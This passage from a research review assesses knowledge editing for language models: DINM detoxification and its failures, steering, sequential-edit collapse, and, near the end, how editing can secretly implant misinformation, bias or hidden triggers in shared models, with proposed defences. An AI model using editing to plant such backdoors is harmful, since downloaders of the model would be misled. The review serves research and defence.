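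The unchanged activations are no evidence for the theory, because DINM edits only one matrix and could not have changed the activations that enter it for a given input. A 2.72% reduction is also weak evidence of erasure, especially as a probe trained on abusive comments may be poor at detecting, say, polite instructions for fraud. The edit may have trained the matrix to produce refusals while the harmful knowledge remained. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical, but some later readers have been less careful. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says their analysis "demonstrates" the difference.

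The account of DPO as routing activations around one small region also turned out to be too simple. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), with Lee as a co-author, tested it on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the feed-forward neurons, some of which reduced toxicity while others promoted its opposite. Yang and colleagues did find that DPO barely changes the value vectors, so the claim that it leaves toxic parameters in place may still be right.

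### Later tests on newer models

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran DINM on SafeEdit in *Adaptive Detoxification*. They also asked the original and edited models the same harmless questions and scored the similarity of the answers out of 100. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, DINM gave safe answers to 99.4% of unseen attacks, but its similarity score was 3.9 and its fluency on harmless requests dropped from 7.9 to 1.2. The edited model was safe largely because it no longer gave useful answers. The benchmark's own tests showed little of this damage, with the question-answering score falling only from 64.8 to 63.0.

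Results on the other models varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 kept a similarity score of 66, but its average defence on unseen attacks was 74%. The defence scores for LLaMA2 match the 2024 paper's to two decimal places, so they are probably not an independent replication.

Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and makes an edited copy. A classifier inside the model sends harmful requests through the copy. On LLaMA3, ToxEdit scored 98.6% on defence and 95 on similarity. When they removed the classifier and used the edited copy for every request, similarity fell to 7. The routing therefore protected ordinary answers, as in SERAC, and harmless requests still went through the original, supposedly toxic matrix.

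The most thorough outside test is *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* by Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026). They noticed that safety classifiers mark meaningless text as safe, such as "Car" repeated many times in reply to a question about how to hack a cash machine. They call this pseudo-detoxification.

They applied DINM to six models and counted both unsafe and repetitive answers. With the settings the 2024 paper had used for LLaMA2, harmful answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B refused without noticeable damage. The learning rate was fifty times the one Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral, but lower rates left many of Mistral's unsafe answers in place, and repetition still increased with more training steps.

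Dong and colleagues then chose the best settings for each model and edited it against ten attacks in a row. A robust method should leave fewer failures after each edit, but this happened only with Llama2-7B. The output of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became repetitive, while on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. Wang and colleagues had left repeated editing for future work, and it matters in practice because developers keep discovering new attacks.

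For most models, an edit made in English also gave little protection in other languages. When the team translated 100 test items into eight languages, including Bengali, Hindi and Thai, only Qwen2-7B with DINM gave consistent results across them.

Other researchers have pursued the same goal with a different method. In *DELMAN*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) argue that DINM is imprecise because it tunes a whole layer, though they did not rerun it. DELMAN finds harmful words in a request and uses MEMIT's calculation to connect them with a refusal. It also trains on neutral questions, such as what a bomb is, so that the word alone does not trigger a refusal. On Vicuna-7B it reduced the success of several attacks, and the model's score on a general conversation test stayed about the same (6.77 before, 6.84 after). However, it relies on individual words, a feature of earlier methods that Zhang's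 group had wanted to get beyond.

### From editing to steering

The group's more recent work on controlling behaviour, including EasyEdit2, puts more weight on steering. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, with Zhang as a corresponding author, argue that steering and weight edits are versions of one operation. If h is the input to a layer with weights W and offset b, then its output after either kind of change is

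h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)·h + (b + m₂Δb)

A steering vector changes only the bias b, LoRA changes only the weight matrix W, and a direct edit can change both. Each change adds to the model's activations, with its strength set by the multipliers m₁ and m₂. This makes the distinction between erasing harmful behaviour and bypassing it less sharp, since DINM's edit to a matrix also works by shifting that matrix's output.

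Xu and colleagues measured the effect of strength on two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each prompt had two matching answers, one with the wanted trait and one with its opposite. They measured preference by the relative probability of the two answers, and utility, meaning the ability to do the task at all, by their combined probability. As strength increased, preference rose steadily and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The weight edits in these experiments altered the same kind of matrix as DINM, and the pattern matches the trade-off between safety and repetition that Dong and colleagues found.

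The proposed explanation is that training leaves a model's activations in a limited region, and that strong interventions push them outside it, where later layers cannot process them properly. Curves based on this idea fit most of the data closely (R² above 0.95). But the curves have several adjustable parameters and the data are smooth, so the close fit is only modest support for the explanation. The utility measure is also narrow, because a good answer in different words would lose points.

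The group used this analysis to develop SPLIT, a training method that raises preference while trying to keep both answers probable. SPLIT usually produced the desired trait more effectively than the alternatives, though on Gemma an older method had a slightly better overall balance for weight edits and LoRA. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

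Outside research does not clearly favour steering over editing. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found in *SteeringSafety* that steering one safety-related behaviour often changes others. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) converted steering vectors into small permanent edits to individual attention heads and neurons. At equal performance on other tasks, these edits improved safety by 17.2% over the best steering method the researchers tested.

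Zhang's group has also tested how precisely steering can control a model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the first level is an enthusiastic tone, the second is celebratory emphasis and the third is the word "hooray". Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 for the trait, following the user's instruction and fluency, and the benchmark combines the three scores.

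On Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method scored 2.94 at the first level and 1.72 at the third, while the two simpler methods fell almost to zero. Plain instructions in the prompt stayed around 3 at every level and did best overall, as they did on Qwen and Llama. DINM's suffix prompt also performed well. However, SteerEval has no safety category and doesn't include users trying to defeat the control, so it does not show whether prompts would still do best under attack.

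## How editing can damage a model or be misused

The standard tests measure each edit separately, but a model in use would need many edits, some of them involving the same facts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the damage this can cause in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Ningyu Zhang, the paper's second author, advocates knowledge editing and has also contributed to the evidence against it.

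### Edits that contradict each other

Edits that bear on the same fact can leave a model inconsistent, a problem the paper calls knowledge conflict. In one example, an edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a later edit changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then stop treating Marie and Jacques as married, but it may still complete the sentence "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie".

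The conflict score measures how often the newer fact wins. For n pairs of edits, it is

Conflict score = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[p′(newᵢ) > p′(oldᵢ)]

where p′ is the probability that the model gives to a fact after both edits. The old fact in the example is that Marie's husband is Jacques. The explicit test states the new fact as the later edit did (Jacques's wife is Maurice), while the implicit test turns it round (Maurice's husband is Jacques).

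Li and colleagues built 2,500 such pairs from Wikidata and tested them on GPT-J and the even smaller GPT2-XL. The table shows percentages, and its last column shows how much the later edit lowered the old fact's probability.

| Method | GPT2-XL, explicit | GPT2-XL, implicit | GPT-J, explicit | GPT-J, implicit | GPT-J, drop in old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80 | 15 | 100 | 4 | 97 |
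| MEND | 89 | 15 | 89 | 6 | 61 |
| ROME | 66 | 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 51 | 2 | 55 | 0 | −1 |

Because ROME ties each edit to a subject's name, the edit about Jacques doesn't change what the model has learned about Marie. When both edits changed the same relation of the same subject, ROME scored above 99% on both models. Fine-tuning failed in a different way. On GPT-J it almost erased the old fact, but the model rarely inferred the reversed version of the new fact.

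Two edits can also conflict through a third fact. If one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and a later one changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German, the model should then give German as the language of *Hamlet*, provided it still retains the fact that Shakespeare wrote the play. In tests of this type on GPT-J, ROME's edits lowered the probability of the connecting fact by 81% on average, although none of them targeted it.

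If a developer corrects a bad edit with another edit, the model may still give the old answer when a question is phrased differently. Li and colleagues suggest using logical rules or a knowledge graph to detect conflicts, but they did not test this.

### Damage that remains after an edit is reversed

Knowledge distortion is damage to a model's knowledge that remains after someone reverses an edit. To measure it, the researchers chose questions with several correct answers, such as where James J. Lovelace studied (the United States Military Academy, Indiana University and three other institutions). They edited the model to replace one correct answer with a wrong one, then edited it again to restore the correct answer. Ideally, this would return the model to its original state.

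Their main measure, the ignore rate, is the share of the other correct answers that became less probable after the round trip. On GPT-J it was 96% for fine-tuning, 91% for MEND, 67% for ROME and 57% for MEMIT. When the correct answers had little in common, such as unrelated awards, the rate rose to 79% for ROME and 72% for MEMIT.

These figures overstate the damage somewhat. The ignore rate counts a tiny drop the same as a large one, and some drop is normal when an edit makes one answer more likely and the rest less likely. The paper also calls the damage irreversible, which is true only if the developer tries to repair it with another edit. Anyone who kept a copy of the original parameters could restore them.

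The proposed remedy, Multi-Label Edit, uses MEMIT to insert several correct answers at once, so that the model does not favour a single one. It cut the ignore rate on GPT-J from 57% to 2%, and from 72% to 4% on the harder questions. However, the success rate of the edits fell from nearly 100% to 94%, and to 80% on the harder questions. On GPT2-XL, it fell by less than three points.

Multi-Label Edit works only if the editor already knows the other correct answers. The researchers took those answers from the dataset they also used for testing, so the result doesn't show that the method protects knowledge the editor hasn't listed.

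### Long runs of edits

Sequential editing means applying edits one after another to the same model without undoing earlier ones. In the group's 2023 comparison, ROME handled about 10 sequential edits but had degraded by the 100th. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), on which Zhang is a corresponding author, extended such tests to 1,000 edits. The table gives its results for LLaMA-2-7B on ZsRE, in percent. FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty meant to protect earlier learning.

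| Method | Reliability, 10 edits | Reliability, 100 edits | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generalization, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 64 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 58 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| FT-EWC | 82 | 83 | 76 | 69 | 8 |
| GRACE | 96 | 96 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 94 | 90 | 77 | 72 | 100 |

WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix of a late layer and puts all edits into the copy. For each question it then calculates

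Δ = ‖a·(W′ − W)‖₂

where a is the input to the matrix, W is the original and W′ is the edited copy. Training makes Δ large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones, and the model uses the copy only when Δ exceeds the lowest value recorded for any edit. To stop edits from overwriting each other, WISE trains groups of them on random subsets of the copy's parameters and merges the results.

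The perfect locality score comes from leaving the original matrix in place. That suits factual updates, but it would be a weakness in a safety edit, because the old behaviour stays in the model and anyone who can get past the routing could bring it back.

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), including Zhang, asked why direct edits do so much harm when they accumulate. On GPT2-XL, a long run of edits increased the norm of the edited matrix (the overall size of its entries) by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. They infer that every edit adds some noise along with the new fact. Their method keeps only the dimensions of an edit that matter most for the new fact and retrains those. It preserved over 70% of the models' general abilities, but the remaining loss could still be serious.

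By 2026, outside researchers had made much longer runs possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one joint calculation but fails well before that when it inserts them one by one. They derived limits on how large the edited weights W can become after t edits:

MEMIT: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₁·t

AlphaEdit: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₂·(1 + log t)

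New method: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₂

MEMIT ignores earlier edits in each calculation, whereas AlphaEdit accounts for them. The new method updates the weights to match the joint solution at every step. The limits only partly explain collapse because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the "constants" c₁ and c₂ can grow with the weights.

After 10,000 single edits from CounterFact, the new version of MEMIT still had a 91.3% success rate on Qwen3-8B. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 72.5% after the first thousand edits. But locality, which the paper defines as the share of questions meant to be unrelated to the edits on which the model kept its original answer, was only 8.8%, down from 11.3% after the first thousand. General benchmark scores can evidently stay stable while many particular answers change.

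Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested many more edits in *More Edits, More Stable*. After about 20,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure on Mistral-7B, though AlphaEdit reached 86% on one dataset with Llama-3-8B. The team's method, StableEdit, rescales the correction signal from each edit according to the average and spread of all earlier signals. It succeeded on 87% of ZsRE edits on Mistral. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, it succeeded on 75% and generalized to 68% of rewordings. The team also ran it for two million edits.

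StableEdit's specificity score, its counterpart to locality, rose from 42% to 56% over those 500,000 edits. Like the locality scores of He and colleagues, it evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, so it cannot show how much of the original model the edits preserved.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Shandong University found evidence of the same general cause in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. A model's general abilities, they found, depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions kept models usable for up to 20,000 edits.

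Stricter tests give much lower limits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for edits about the same subject and tests whether models can use the new facts when following instructions. The paper reports an overall score of 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

The old limit of a few dozen edits no longer holds for factual updates in general. It may still hold for safety edits, because these long runs consisted of factual edits, and DINM had trouble on most models within ten successive edits against attacks.

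### Do factual edits weaken safety?

Editing a fact might also damage a model's safety training. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with sequential edits from CounterFact and concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety.

Their study covered several editing methods and models, including versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. They used two safety tests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and ToxiGen tests how well it classifies statements as hateful or not. The table shows the scores, in percent, after editing with ROME.

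| Model and number of edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat, 0 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7B-chat, 20 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama2-7B-chat, 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama2-7B-chat, 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 20 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 50 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 100 | 18.8 | 28.3 | 52.5 |

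TruthfulQA scores did fall at 50 edits, but MMLU scores fell too, so the model was getting worse in general. With MEMIT, 50 edits lowered the TruthfulQA score by only one or two points. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study provides little evidence about whether factual edits weaken refusals.

The ToxiGen scores are even weaker evidence. With two possible labels, guessing gives about 50%, which is roughly what the unedited models scored. Li and colleagues noticed that many safety scores improved after 100 edits and suspected that the editing had badly disrupted the models' knowledge. Their results support this, since several heavily edited models scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33% on ToxiGen. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some broken models labeled every statement toxic and others labeled every statement non-toxic.

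The results for general ability are more convincing. Most methods did little harm up to about 20 edits, but ROME broke Llama2-7B within 100 edits and MEMIT broke it within 500. After 10,000 edits, models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, MEND appeared to leave Llama2-7B intact even after 1,000 edits, with stable benchmark scores. This is hard to reconcile with the WISE experiments, in which MEND's reliability and locality on the same model fell to zero after 100 edits. The studies used different datasets, and the first did not measure whether the edits worked, so its stable scores may not mean that MEND could edit successfully at that scale.

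The claim that larger models have fewer side effects also looks doubtful. After ten ROME edits, the Pythia model with one billion parameters still scored about 25% on MMLU, while the 12-billion-parameter model's score fell from 26% to 3%.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reported in their survey that editing did little harm to general ability. The two findings are compatible, because Zhang's team made only five consecutive edits, using recent facts from Wikidata, and the 2024 study found almost no damage after five edits either. With ROME and MEMIT, large losses on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B came only after 50 or more edits, although some other combinations of method and model failed after 10 or 20. The 2024 study also inserted false facts rather than recent true ones. The survey's result is therefore good evidence about occasional corrections, but not about the continual updates that a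 model in use would need.

### Deliberate misuse

The ethics statement in the group's 2023 comparison warns that people with bad intentions could use editing to make models produce harmful output. It calls for safeguards but does not specify any. The ethics statement in *Unveiling the Pitfalls* deals only with offensive content in the data.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that misuse deserves more attention, in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*. They argue that the qualities that make editing useful also attract attackers. Free software, including EasyEdit, lets people with little technical skill edit models. Editing needs few examples and little computing power, and an edited model may behave normally on everything except the edited subject. They review studies in which researchers used editing to insert misinformation, bias and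 hidden triggers, or to weaken safety training. In some of these studies, a harmful edit on one topic also made models less safe on others.

The danger is greatest for models that anyone can download, modify and share. Youssef and colleagues point out that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face do not check whether a modified model is what its publisher says it is. Someone could offer a model that really is better at summarising news but also contains false claims. Users who noticed an error would probably assume it was an ordinary AI mistake.

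Youssef and colleagues argue that the damage editing does to models doesn't rule it out as a practical weapon, because researchers are quickly fixing the side effects. A simpler reason is that an attacker may need only a few edits, which the evidence on sequential editing suggests usually do little visible harm. The weak results on rewording and inference also hinder an attacker less than a developer, because an attacker can succeed with only some of a model's users, while a developer has to block every version of a harmful request.

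Another objection is that unedited models already contain bias and misinformation. Youssef and colleagues respond that edits can be more targeted, and so can go undetected by tests that look for broad patterns. Attackers can also change a model's behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning, but this usually needs more data. Editing adds risk mainly by making such changes easier to carry out and harder to spot. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reported that malicious edits could reliably lead models to wrong or unsafe conclusions while largely preserving their general abilities.

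Existing defences are limited. Classifiers can often detect an edited fact from a model's internal states and output probabilities, but they need suitable training examples and do worse on edits made with auxiliary networks, as in MEND. Researchers have also reversed edits made through the prompt, as in IKE, but Youssef and colleagues knew of no tests of this approach on parameter edits.

They therefore call for tools that can detect from a model's weights whether someone has edited it, and what the edits were. They also want platforms to verify how publishers produced a modified model, and propose badges for those who disclose their edits. Verification would do more against an attacker than a voluntary badge, which a dishonest publisher could choose not to apply for. Their most ambitious idea is a model that loses its general abilities if someone edits it without a private key. They admit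 this would be hard to build. It would also have to withstand fine-tuning to be of much use.
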